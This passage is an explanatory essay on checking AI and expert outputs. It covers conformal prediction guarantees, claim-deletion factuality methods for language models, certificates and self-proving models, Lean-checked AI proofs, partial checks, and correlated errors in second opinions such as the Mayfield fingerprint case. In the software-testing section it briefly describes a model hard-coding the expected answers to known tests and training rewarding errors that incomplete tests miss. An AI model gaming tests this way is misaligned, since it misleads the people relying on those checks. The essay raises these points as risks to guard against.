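The pharmacist would prefer conditional coverage, a guarantee of at least 90% coverage for this exact scan, whatever it looks like. Vovk proved that no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind without further assumptions, and Lei and Wasserman (2012) also proved this in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*. If the answer is a number, such as a blood level, the method must give infinitely wide ranges. If the answer comes from a list, every item, however absurd, must have at least a 90% chance of being in the set. The average set then contains at least 90% of the list, and the program that never looks at the scan already achieves this minimum.

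No two handwritten scans are identical, so the calibration set contains no copy of this one. Suppose a method usually gives this scan a small set of drugs that leaves out warfarin, a blood thinner. Imagine a second world that is the same as ours except that scans almost identical to this one are prescriptions for warfarin. If such scans are rare enough, 99 calibration examples will almost never include one. The data will then look the same in both worlds, and the method will return the same small set, which is wrong in the second world. To be right 90% of the time on scans like this one in every possible world, the method has to include warfarin at least 90% of the time. The same argument applies to every other drug on the list.

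The second world is far-fetched, and a user willing to rule it out can get a stronger guarantee. Lei and Wasserman show that if the probabilities change smoothly between similar inputs, coverage at each input can approach the target as the data grow. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites a method by Zhang and Candès that comes close to the target if the scores follow a mixture of distributions. These assumptions may be reasonable, but the user can't confirm them with 99 scans. The impossibility result also doesn't apply to an input that recurs in exactly the same form, such as a standard typed order, because the pharmacists can calibrate on its earlier copies.

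A weaker demand is at least 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases, however someone draws the group. The pharmacists could meet it by raising overall coverage to 99%. Misses would then make up at most 1% of all cases, so even if they all fell in one group containing 10% of cases, that group would still have 90% coverage. But the threshold would be the highest of the 99 calibration scores, and the sets could be very large. Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can do better than this. The difficulty comes from including every possible group, even one made up of unrelated patients whose only common feature is that the method fails on them.

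### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

The problem is much easier if the pharmacists care about only a few particular groups. If those groups don't overlap, the pharmacists can calibrate each one separately, as Vovk describes, and the ranking argument then applies within each group. A 90% rate requires at least nine calibration examples per group, and many more to keep the actual coverage close to 90%.

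Vovk also allows groups based on the right answer, which would help with the pharmacy's other task of separating dangerous prescriptions from safe ones. Without such groups, a program that called every prescription safe would have 99% coverage. With separate calibration on dangerous and safe prescriptions, the set has to include "dangerous" for at least 90% of the dangerous ones. But a pharmacist can't learn from this guarantee, or from a false-negative rate, how often a prescription is really dangerous when the set contains only "dangerous".

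Many useful groups overlap, such as children's prescriptions and blurred scans. In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) handle this by letting the threshold vary with the input. The threshold might start at 0.80, then rise by 0.04 if the patient is a child and by 0.10 if the scan is blurred. They use quantile regression to choose these adjustments so that about 10% of the scores in each group lie above the threshold. To make the proof work, they include the new case in the calculation and consider each value its unknown score could take.

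This guarantees at least 90% coverage in each chosen group. For continuous scores, they also prove that a group's coverage exceeds the target by at most

*number of groups / [(N + 1) × the group's share of cases]*

With 999 calibration examples and five groups, a group containing 10% of cases will have coverage between 90% and 95%. With 50 groups, the upper limit for a group of that size rises to 140%. Coverage can't exceed 100% anyway, so the prediction sets might be far larger than they need to be.

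The same method can protect against changes in the mix of cases. If coverage is at least 90% for children and at least 90% for adults, overall coverage is at least 90% whatever the proportion of children. Gibbs and colleagues extend this to reweightings that don't follow group boundaries, such as giving more weight to patients close to a particular age. When there are too many possible reweightings for an exact guarantee, they estimate the coverage under each one.

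The pharmacists still face the reference class problem, because they have to decide which groups matter. Coverage could be much lower for children with blurred scans than for children or blurred scans in general, unless the pharmacists also made that combination a group.

### Deleting claims until the rest is true

A chatbot's answer to an open question doesn't come from a fixed list, so users can't simply keep the most likely options. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), by Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto, adapts conformal prediction to such answers by removing doubtful claims, with the aim that everything left is true in a chosen share of answers.

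The method first splits each answer into separate claims and gives each claim an uncertainty score. For each of 99 calibration answers, someone marks the false claims and records the lowest uncertainty score among them. Deleting every claim in that answer with that score or higher would leave only true claims. For a 90% rate, the cutoff is the 10th smallest of the 99 recorded scores, and the method deletes every claim in a new answer that scores above it. A false claim survives only if the lowest score among the new answer's false claims is one of the 10 smallest of all 100 such scores. By the ranking argument, this happens at most 10% of the time.

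An answer with every claim deleted counts as entirely correct, so the rate means little without knowing how much text is left. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) found that very little text was left in the tests they report in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*. They had small open models write about eight kinds of topic, such as cities and films, with 300 texts for each, and set a target of 80%. They compared the original method with an adaptive version, which predicts from the prompt's wording how strict the cutoff should be.

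| | Original, Mistral 7B | Adaptive, Mistral 7B | Original, Gemma 3 12B | Adaptive, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage on the worst topic | 73% | 79% | 65% | 78% |
| Coverage on the best topic | 86% | 82% | 88% | 81% |
| True claims deleted | 82.2% | 82.0% | 81.3% | 80.7% |
| Claims left per answer | 3.66 | 3.73 | 4.64 | 4.82 |

The adaptive version made coverage much more even across topics, without being told each prompt's topic. But both versions deleted about four-fifths of the true claims, and about one in five of the shortened texts still contained a false claim. The adaptive version deleted between 79% and 92% of all claims, true and false, depending on the topic and model.

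One reason for these losses is that a text counts as a failure if it has even one false claim. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, four claims will all be true 81% of the time, but 20 claims only 36% of the time. The other reason is that the uncertainty scores separated false claims from true ones poorly, so removing most of the false claims meant removing most of the true ones too. A better score would keep more text at the same rate.

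OpenAI's GPT-4o marked which claims were true, and on a sample of 40 it did not always agree with people. The guarantee is therefore about claims that GPT-4o would mark as true, which are not quite the same as claims that are true.

### Several answers, at least one of them right

Another approach is to sample several answers from a model and keep a set that should contain at least one correct answer. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) do this with the method of Gibbs and colleagues, using a threshold that depends on how difficult the question seems. They tested it on GSM8K mathematics problems and TriviaQA general-knowledge questions, with Meta's Llama 3 8B generating the answers and a separate system scoring each one.

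| Method | GSM8K (target 95%): overall | Worst group | Answers kept | TriviaQA (target 70%): overall | Worst group | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked answer only | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 | 73.4% | 55.9% | 1.00 |
| One threshold for all questions | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 | 69.5% | 49.3% | 0.90 |
| Varying threshold, shortened sets | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 | 68.4% | 62.8% | 0.88 |
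| Varying threshold, stricter, full sets | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 | 70.0% | 69.2% | 0.99 |

On both tests, using one threshold for all questions came close to the overall target but fell well short in the worst group. Varying the threshold helped, especially on TriviaQA. On GSM8K, it was barely better than taking only the top-ranked answer, which reached 86.5% in the worst group, and it still left the worst group about six points below the 95% target. The guarantee covered certain smooth reweightings by difficulty, not each of the five difficulty groups that Ye and colleagues used to measure the results.

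A set like this is of limited use to someone who has to act. If it contains two different doses, the pharmacist knows that one of them is probably right but not which one to dispense.

Sometimes none of the sampled answers is right, and no threshold for choosing among them can fix that. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the calibration set to estimate the lowest error rate that can be guaranteed. If no sampled answer is right for 12 of 99 calibration questions, that minimum is 12/100, so a 90% guarantee is impossible. Drawing more samples may lower this minimum. Li and colleagues prefer sets of answers to deleting claims from an answer, which they say can leave it too vague to be useful.

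### When the cases change after calibration

In the earlier example, coverage was 95% on easy scans and 70% on hard ones. If the hospital takes over a clinic whose doctors have poor handwriting and half of all scans become hard, coverage falls to 82.5%. The guarantee doesn't apply because the new scans are not exchangeable with the calibration scans.

One remedy is to reweight the calibration examples to match the new mix. If children made up 10% of the calibration set but make up half of the new patients, each child's score gets a weight of 5 and each adult's about 0.56. The threshold then comes from the weighted scores. Gibbs and colleagues credit Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) with this approach for cases where the change is known, and cite later methods that estimate the change from new inputs without their right answers. Rubashevskii and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Lin and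 colleagues that applies the idea to language models by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new prompt.

Reweighting gives a few examples a lot of influence, so the calibration set carries less information. With the weights above, 99 calibration scans, 10 of them children's, carry about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed. If a new drug comes onto the market whose name looks like "methotrexate" in bad handwriting, the same scan can have a different right answer than before, and reweighting old scans won't reveal that.

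If the right answers become known soon after each case, the pharmacists can adjust the threshold as they go. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that raises the threshold after every miss and lowers it slightly after every success. In the long run, the share of misses approaches the target even if the data keep changing. But this too is an average over time, so a hospital could have 90% coverage for the year and much lower coverage in the week after a change.

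### Acting only on one-answer sets

A pharmacist might accept the model's reading whenever the set contains a single drug and check everything else by hand. The error rate among the accepted readings can then be higher than 10%, even if the sets have exactly the promised coverage overall, as they do in this invented example.

| Size of set | Cases | Right drug in set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
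| One drug | 600 | 510 | 85% |
| Two or more drugs | 400 | 390 | 97.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The pharmacist acts on the 600 one-drug sets and is wrong 15% of the time. Larger sets have more chances to include the right drug, so they can raise average coverage even though the pharmacist never relies on the model in those cases. But if many of the misses are empty sets, coverage among one-drug sets may be well above 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore recommend measuring coverage separately for each set size.

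If the pharmacists fix the rule for selecting outputs in advance, they can treat the selected cases as a group. For example, if they plan to act only when the model gives its top answer a probability of at least 95%, they can calibrate using only the scans that meet that condition. One-drug sets are harder because the threshold determines which scans produce them, and the threshold depends on the calibration data. The pharmacists could use one batch of scans to choose the threshold and a second to count how often the one-drug sets are wrong.

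Other methods directly control the errors among selected outputs. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès, 2023) introduced a method that picks outputs from a batch of new cases while keeping the false discovery rate, the average share of wrong outputs among those picked, below a chosen level. *Conformal Alignment* (Yu Gui, Ying Jin and Zhimei Ren, 2024) adapted it to language models, and one of the tasks was to select computer-written radiology reports that were good enough to use.

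This is much closer to what the pharmacist needs, but the false discovery rate is an average over batches, and a batch from which the method picks nothing counts as having no errors. Suppose it picks a single output from one batch in ten and nothing from the rest. If half of those outputs were wrong, the false discovery rate would still be 5%.

### What a user may say about one set

Before a new scan arrives, there is at least a 90% chance that its set will contain the right drug, provided the scan is exchangeable with the calibration scans. Once the pharmacist has seen the scan and its set, the chance may be different, because both are evidence of how hard this case is.

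A pharmacist looking at the set "methotrexate, metolazone" can correctly say, "This set comes from a procedure that includes the right drug at least 90% of the time, on average over calibration sets and over new prescriptions like the ones we calibrated on." A common mistake is to say, "There is at least a 90% chance that this prescription is for methotrexate or metolazone." The program that never looks at the scan shows the difference. Its 90% guarantee is valid, but when it returns an empty list, the chance that the list contains the right drug is zero.

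## When can the output itself be checked?

Every rate discussed so far, including a conformal guarantee, is an average over many cases. The 1996 National Academies committee on DNA evidence argued in its report that courts don't need to debate an error rate when the question of a false match "can be put to direct test". A second laboratory can test another part of the same sample.

The committee wanted investigators to divide each item of evidence as early as possible, ideally before anyone extracted DNA, and to have different people handle each part. If an analyst at one laboratory swaps two tubes, analysts at another are very unlikely to make the same swap. The committee added that people who allege a mix-up lose credibility if they have turned down a retest.

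A retest can't reveal a mistake made before the sample was divided. Suppose the chance of a false match is 1 in 1,000, and a tenth of that risk comes from early mistakes, such as an officer putting the suspect's blood in the wrong bag. Two laboratories working independently would both make false matches of their own only about once in a million cases, but an early mistake would mislead them both. A second match therefore lowers the false-positive probability tenfold, to about 1 in 10,000, and a third would lower it almost no further.

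The pharmacist with a flagged prescription can do even better by phoning the doctor to ask what dose they meant. The 68% chance that a flag is wrong then affects only how many calls are unnecessary. The 9,707 clearances are harder to check, because phoning about every one would defeat the purpose of having a model.

### Answers that come with their own evidence

Computer scientists have worked on the same idea since the 1980s. In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed that programmers write a small checker to go with a program. The checker establishes whether the program's output for one input is right, not whether the program works in general. Blum and Kannan wanted checking to take much less time than solving the problem, which also prevents the checker from being a second copy of the program.

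Factorisation is a simple case. If a program returns 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051, anyone can multiply them and see that the answer is right. Whether the program is right 98% of the time or 2% makes no difference. For a very large number, finding the factors can take years of computing, while multiplying them takes a fraction of a second.

A certificate is extra output that lets a simple, trusted procedure confirm the answer. A certifying algorithm produces one with every answer, and "yes" and "no" answers may need different kinds. Suppose a patient needs five drugs, A to E, through two intravenous lines. Certain pairs must not share a line, and a program has to decide whether two lines are enough. Mathematicians call this two-colouring a graph, with the drugs as points, the forbidden pairs as links and the lines as colours.

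If the forbidden pairs are A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E, the program returns "yes" and puts A, C and E in one line and B and D in the other. A nurse can confirm this by checking the four pairs. If E–A is also forbidden, the program returns "no" and the loop A–B–C–D–E–A. Neighbouring drugs in the loop must go in different lines, which puts A, C and E together, but E and A can't share a line. The same conflict arises in every loop with an odd number of drugs, and two lines are always enough if there is no such loop, so a certificate exists for either answer.

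The nurse needs the right list of forbidden pairs but doesn't need to know anything about the program. If someone left a dangerous pair off the list, the certificate would still be valid for that list, but it wouldn't cover the missing pair.

A checker can use randomness to confirm that C is the product of two large matrices A and B. It picks a random column of zeros and ones, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less computation than multiplying A by B again. If C is wrong, each random column exposes the error at least half the time, so the chance that twenty of them all fail to expose it is at most one in a million. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) develops checks for other questions about matrices, in which the checker sends the program a series of challenges.

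Unlike a benchmark error rate, that one-in-a-million chance comes from the checker's own random choices, so it holds for these particular matrices, however unusual they are, and nobody has to choose a reference class.

### Models trained to prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues extend this approach to AI models. They describe a student, Bob, whose language model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks and has just answered his question with "42". Bob can't tell from the benchmark score whether 42 is right. They propose a "self-proving" model, which gives its answer and then responds to a verifier, a fixed program that people have written and analysed by hand. The verifier then accepts or rejects the answer.

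The verifier must meet two conditions. Completeness requires that some honest prover can always convince it of a right answer. Soundness requires that for every input and every wrong answer, no model can convince it with a probability above a small number s, even a model that knows the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power:

*P(verifier accepts | answer is wrong) ≤ s*

Like a false-positive rate, s is not the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. If a model gives nine wrong answers for every right one that it can prove, and s is one in a million, at most about 1 in 110,000 accepted answers will be wrong. The pharmacy model's false-positive rate was an average over safe prescriptions, whereas s applies to each input separately.

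Amit and colleagues tested the idea by training a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 252 and 105, the answer is 21. The proof is a pair of multipliers, here −2 and 5, and the verifier confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that −2 × 252 + 5 × 105 = 21. Any number that divides both 252 and 105 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. In this case s is zero, because no multipliers can make the verifier accept a wrong answer.

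The model was trained in several ways. In transcript learning, it imitates complete examples of answers and proofs that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it generates its own answers and proofs and learns from those the verifier accepts, so it must start with some ability to prove its answers. A third version adds intermediate steps of the calculation to the transcripts.

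| Training | Right answers | Right answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The last model is the least accurate but the most useful to someone with a single question, because they can be certain of its answer 96% of the time and can never be certain of the first model's. When the verifier rejects the last model's proof, the answer is still right about two times in three (2.6 of the remaining 4 percentage points). The 96% is also an average, so the model is not guaranteed to produce an accepted proof for any particular question.

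This experiment shows that the approach is possible but not yet that it is useful, since a method more than 2,000 years old finds common divisors without any errors. Each skill also needed its own model and verifier. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, cites a 1992 proof that verifiers exist, in theory, for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But somebody has to define exactly what counts as a right answer.

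Later researchers have tried to avoid writing the verifier by hand. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies learned verifiers, and *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses an ordinary language model as the verifier. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, that model's verdicts were close to chance because it lacked the knowledge to judge the arguments. Such a verifier can make mistakes, as a human reviewer can, so it gives less assurance than confirming a factorisation by multiplication. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) keeps exact verifiers and uses language-model agents as provers. In its six families of tasks with randomised checks, a wrong answer has less than a 1 in 8 million chance of passing.

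*Sable* (2026) describes a way to prove that a particular language model, with particular weights, produced a given output. That would help the pharmacist check that the developer hadn't substituted a cheaper model for the one in the hospital's trial. Such a proof is evidence of what Swofford and colleagues call method conformance, but the output is still as likely to be wrong as the model's other answers to similar questions. The system as built also suits only models whose weights are already public, because about 19,000 proofs reveal enough to reconstruct the weights.

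### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics now has the strongest examples of AI outputs that people can trust individually. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core, called the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules.

On 26 October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis states that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. OpenAI's algorithm needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough, however small c is.

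The refutation came with a Lean proof, so people can check it without knowing how often OpenAI's models get proofs wrong. The proof would be just as valid if the model had failed a thousand times first. By contrast, a developer can make a model look better than it is on a benchmark by reporting only the best of many results.

Readers must still trust the kernel, any axioms the proof assumes, and the formal statement. A proof could assume its own conclusion as an axiom, but the kernel and axioms are a fairly small worry because Lean can list the axioms and other people can run the proof through independent checkers. The formal statement may also express a different theorem from the one people intended. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch argues that this risk, rather than bugs in Lean, is the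 problem.

A small slip can make a statement worthless. Suppose the Lean statement had required only that, for each number of variables, some program solves every 3-SAT formula of that size quickly. This is trivially true, because there are finitely many different formulas of each size and a program could contain a table of all the answers. Lean would have accepted a proof of it, even though the hypothesis is about a single program that works for every size.

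OpenAI's statement doesn't have this kind of flaw. Szeider examined it the day after the announcement, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker limit on the running time than the paper gives. Lance Fortnow, Gasarch's co-blogger, also mentions the weaker limit in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The difference matters to someone who wants to cite the exact running time, but either limit refutes the hypothesis. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input that could fit in a computer's memory, so a scheduler would gain nothing by using it, even though the theorem is true.

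Anthropic published its own refutation with a Lean proof. According to the company's paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. The kernel still checked the logic, so this is less alarming than the headline suggests. Readers who don't trust the comparison can read the formal statement, which is much shorter than the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that, for another set of results, a reader has twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages.

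A correct Lean theorem doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct, because the two may prove the result differently. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) distinguishes translating a statement faithfully from translating the argument for it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can "blow up". It found that the Lean versions of several intermediate results are weaker than those in the accompanying paper because they assume more. This is a good reason to check the paper's argument separately, but not to doubt the final theorem, provided its Lean statement is right.

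The formal proof may also cover only some of a paper's claims. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a claim about when a four-dimensional shape must be an ordinary sphere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean checked a single counterexample. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but OpenAI's papers also state that there are infinitely many, which the Lean proof doesn't show.

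Mistranslated statements are common enough to matter when nobody reads them closely. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Azim Ospanov and colleagues reviewed a widely used set of competition problems and found that the formal and ordinary versions differed for more than half of them. Some of the differences made the problem easier. The best reported success rates at the time were 97% for translating problems and 69% for proving them, which together would suggest about 67% for the whole task. But when systems had to start from the ordinary wording and prove the right statement, the best result was about 36%. Translation has probably improved since, and a famous conjecture gets far more scrutiny than a competition problem. A company that automatically translates thousands of its own claims into Lean is more exposed to mistranslation than OpenAI was with the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

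### Checks that catch only some errors

Most outputs don't come with a certificate, but people can often check part of them.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a legal citation | The case exists | It may not support the claim |
| Read the cited passage | The passage supports the claim | A later or more important case may be missing |
| Run software tests | The program works on those inputs | It may fail on others, or the tests may be wrong |
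| Repeat a measurement | A one-off slip is unlikely | The sample or the method may be faulty |

The value of a check depends on the share of wrong outputs that pass it. Suppose a model supplies 100 citations, and 90 are good, 3 are to invented cases, and 7 are to real cases that don't support the claim. Looking up every case removes the 3 invented ones but leaves 7 bad citations among 97, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 7%. If every correct output passes a check, the likelihood ratio for passing is 1 divided by the share of wrong outputs that pass. Here that is 1/0.7, or about 1.4. For a verifier with a soundness error of one in a million, it would be at least a million.

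Courts have concentrated on invented cases because these are embarrassing and easy to prove. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reports that one database lists more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucination in legal matters. A model rule that New York judges may adopt requires anyone who uses AI in a court filing to review the filing carefully and make sure it contains no fictitious cases. Williams also cites a study in which commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Many such answers would pass if someone checked only that the cited case exists.

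Williams distinguishes errors of commission, such as a misquoted judgment, from errors of omission, such as a binding precedent the model missed. A reader can check a quotation against its source, but finding a missing precedent means doing the research again. The pharmacy model's clearances have the same problem, because each one amounts to a claim that there was nothing to find.

A law firm could have its researchers redo 100 of a model's searches and count how often the model missed a binding case, which would help the firm decide whether it could skip the research for other documents. Williams therefore goes too far in concluding that statistical methods don't apply to a generated document and that we can learn nothing about other outputs by judging one.

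Software tests have a different gap, which is that they cover only some inputs. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Jiawei Liu and colleagues took a popular set of programming problems and gave it 80 times as many tests. Language models' pass rates fell by as much as 29%, because programs that had passed the original tests were wrong on other inputs. The models are old, but passing a handful of tests is still weak evidence that a program works on other inputs.

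Tests are weaker still if the model has seen them or trained against them. A program could contain the expected answers to ten known tests and do nothing else useful. Training against incomplete tests can also reward whatever errors the tests miss. Testers can reduce these risks by choosing inputs at random after the model has written the program. Training against a sound verifier doesn't reward wrong answers, because the verifier rejects all of them.

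For some tasks, checking each output is easier than testing the program. If a program sorts patients by date of birth, a few lines of code can confirm that the dates are in order and that nobody has been added or lost. The hospital can run that check on every list, so even a bug that appears once in a million lists will trigger an alarm when it occurs.

Like a DNA retest, repeating a measurement on the same sample can miss an error in the sample itself. If blood cells burst while a nurse is drawing blood, potassium leaks out of them and the laboratory reports a level that is too high. Testing the same tube again will give the same misleading result, so the doctor needs a fresh sample. Similarly, running a model again on a badly scanned prescription can repeat an error caused by the scan. A better check is to scan the paper again or type in the dose by hand.

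### Questions without a cheap check

A good check needs a clear rule for what counts as right and a way to apply it that is easier than solving the whole problem. Diagnoses, forecasts and judgements of intent often lack at least one of these. A tumour is either malignant or not, but finding out may take a biopsy, which costs money and can cause harm. The outcome of a forecast is known only after people have had to act on it, and even then, one dry day can't show that a 70% chance of rain was wrong. If a lawyer asks a model whether the sender of an email meant to deceive someone, no instrument can measure that intent, and a later court verdict would be another judgement about the same evidence.

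People can still test something that should be true if the output is right. Suppose a model suggests that a patient has a blood clot in the lung, and the doctor thinks the chance is 50%. A cheap blood test called D-dimer is positive for nearly all patients with such a clot, but also for many without one. If those rates are 97% and 50%, a positive result raises the chance only to 66%, while a negative result lowers it to 6%. The test is much better at refuting the model's suggestion than at confirming it.

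Readers can test a model's forecasts against each other. If a model gives a 30% chance that a drug shortage will begin by June and a 20% chance that it will begin by December, at least one number must be wrong, because every shortage that begins by June also begins by December. A model that passes this test may still give badly wrong probabilities for both dates.

For the email, the lawyer can check the facts that the model's answer depends on. If the model inferred deceit on the grounds that the sender had already read a report contradicting the email, the lawyer can check when the report was delivered. The inference fails if the report arrived a week after the email. If it arrived a week before, the sender may have read it and lied, or may never have opened it.

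## How much does a second opinion add?

When nobody can check an output directly, people usually ask another expert or run another model. Unlike a program that checks a certificate, this reviewer can also be wrong, so a second opinion is useful only to the extent that the reviewer avoids the mistakes made in the original output.

In the Ames study, examiners declared a false match in 1.52% of comparisons between cartridge cases fired from different guns. David Kaye calculated on his blog, Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law, that if two examiners each have that error rate and err independently, both will declare a false match in only 0.0152², or 0.023%, of such comparisons. He suggested that the errors might be independent if the second examiner didn't know the first one's answer.

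The figure is much higher if the errors are related. Let p be each examiner's error rate and ρ the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always err on the same comparisons. Then

*P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)*

With p at 1.52% and ρ at 0.3, both examiners are wrong 0.47% of the time, about twenty times as often as under independence.

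Dividing by p gives p + ρ(1 − p), or 31%, as the chance that the second examiner repeats the first's false match. So an examiner who is wrong on only 1.5% of different-gun comparisons can miss nearly a third of the errors that a second opinion is supposed to catch. A single declared match in the Ames study had a likelihood ratio of about 65. An independent second match would raise that to about 4,300, but with a correlation of 0.3 it would reach only about 210.

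Errors can be correlated even if the examiners never speak to each other. Suppose 1 in 20 different-gun comparisons is so misleading that any examiner has a 30% chance of declaring a false match, and no examiner makes a mistake on the rest. Each examiner's error rate is 1.5%, but both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.3², or 0.45%, of comparisons, which is a correlation of 0.29. Hiding the first answer from the second examiner would not reduce that correlation.

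### Four examiners and one wrong match

After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid on 11 March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag and sent an image of it to the FBI. According to *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, an FBI examiner identified the print on 19 March as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of their unit reviewed it and agreed.

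On 13 April the Spanish police reported a negative result, but the FBI stood by the match and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. A court-appointed expert also concluded that the print was his. On 19 May the Spanish police told the FBI that the print came from an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield was released the next day, after two weeks in custody.

If four examiners each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match, all four would be wrong about the same print once in a trillion times. These errors were clearly not independent. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that one major cause was the similarity between the two men's prints, since as many as ten features of the print from the bag fitted both men's fingers. The FBI had found Mayfield by searching a huge database for the most similar prints, and such a search also finds the wrong prints that are most likely to fool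 an examiner. One expert told the investigators that he had come across 25 to 30 false identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and all but one involved a computer search.

The FBI examiners also reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print. They marked five features on the print from the bag that Daoud's finger doesn't have. The image was blurred or ambiguous at all five points. The first examiner had marked none of them when he prepared the print for the database search, before he saw Mayfield's print.

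Knowing a colleague's answer can bias an examiner too. The unit head admitted that his high regard for the first two examiners had biased his review. The formal verifier was someone else, who declined to be interviewed. The investigators did not find enough evidence that the FBI's procedure had biased the verifier, partly because the court's expert had reached the same conclusion without pressure to agree with colleagues. But that expert knew the FBI's answer, and later described when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His agreement is therefore evidence against workplace pressure as the cause, but not against bias from knowing the first answer.

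The unit head also said that since 2001 he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. Independent verifiers would probably have disagreed now and then, if only by mistake.

The Spanish police also knew the FBI's answer, so their disagreement is stronger evidence than the others' agreement. A reviewer who tends to accept the first answer will often agree even when it is wrong, but is unlikely to object without a good reason.

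### Does blind verification work?

In blind verification, the second examiner doesn't know what the first one concluded. A panel of fingerprint experts recommended this practice after the Mayfield case. According to a follow-up report quoted in Forensic Resources' *Review of the FBI's Progress Responding to the Recommendations*, the FBI has since adopted it for certain cases, including those with a single identification.

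*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates how many errors a second examiner would catch. In an initial test, examiners wrongly excluded the true source in 8.8% of same-finger comparisons. When they saw the same prints again months later, they repeated 30% of those errors. A different examiner working independently would have repeated only 19% of the original errors, so blind verification would have exposed the other 81%. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.11. The correlation is so low partly because a few examiners made a disproportionate share of the errors, and a randomly chosen second examiner was probably more reliable. These figures are for missed matches, though, and false matches like Mayfield's could be more or less correlated.

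There is less evidence on what happens when the second examiner knows the first examiner's answer. Scurich and Albright found only one study of verification in firearms work, the European one in which blind reviewers had five times the odds of disagreeing. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status than the second, which suggests deference. But the study used real cases, where the correct answer isn't known, so we can't tell how many of the extra disagreements were corrections and how many were new errors.

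Scurich and Albright call non-blind verification "worse than ineffective" to the extent that it gives a false impression of independent agreement. They cite an examiner in the 2023 bullet test who declared a false match and had a colleague verify it. The colleague knew the examiner's conclusion and agreed without further discussion. Their criticism is fair if a court hears that two examiners "independently" found a match. But a colleague who knows the first conclusion could still notice a mislabelled sample, so it is better to describe such a review accurately than to abolish it.

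### Agreement and accuracy

Laboratories can measure agreement on real cases, but not accuracy, because nobody knows the right answers. Swofford and colleagues warn against reporting agreement as if it were accuracy, because agreement measures reproducibility, meaning whether different analysts get the same result from the same evidence. Examiners who declared every pair a match would agree perfectly and be wrong about every pair that came from different guns.

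Disagreement between two examiners sets a lower limit on their average error rate. If they give opposite answers on 4% of comparisons, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 2%. But even complete agreement doesn't set an upper limit unless we also know how correlated their errors are.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

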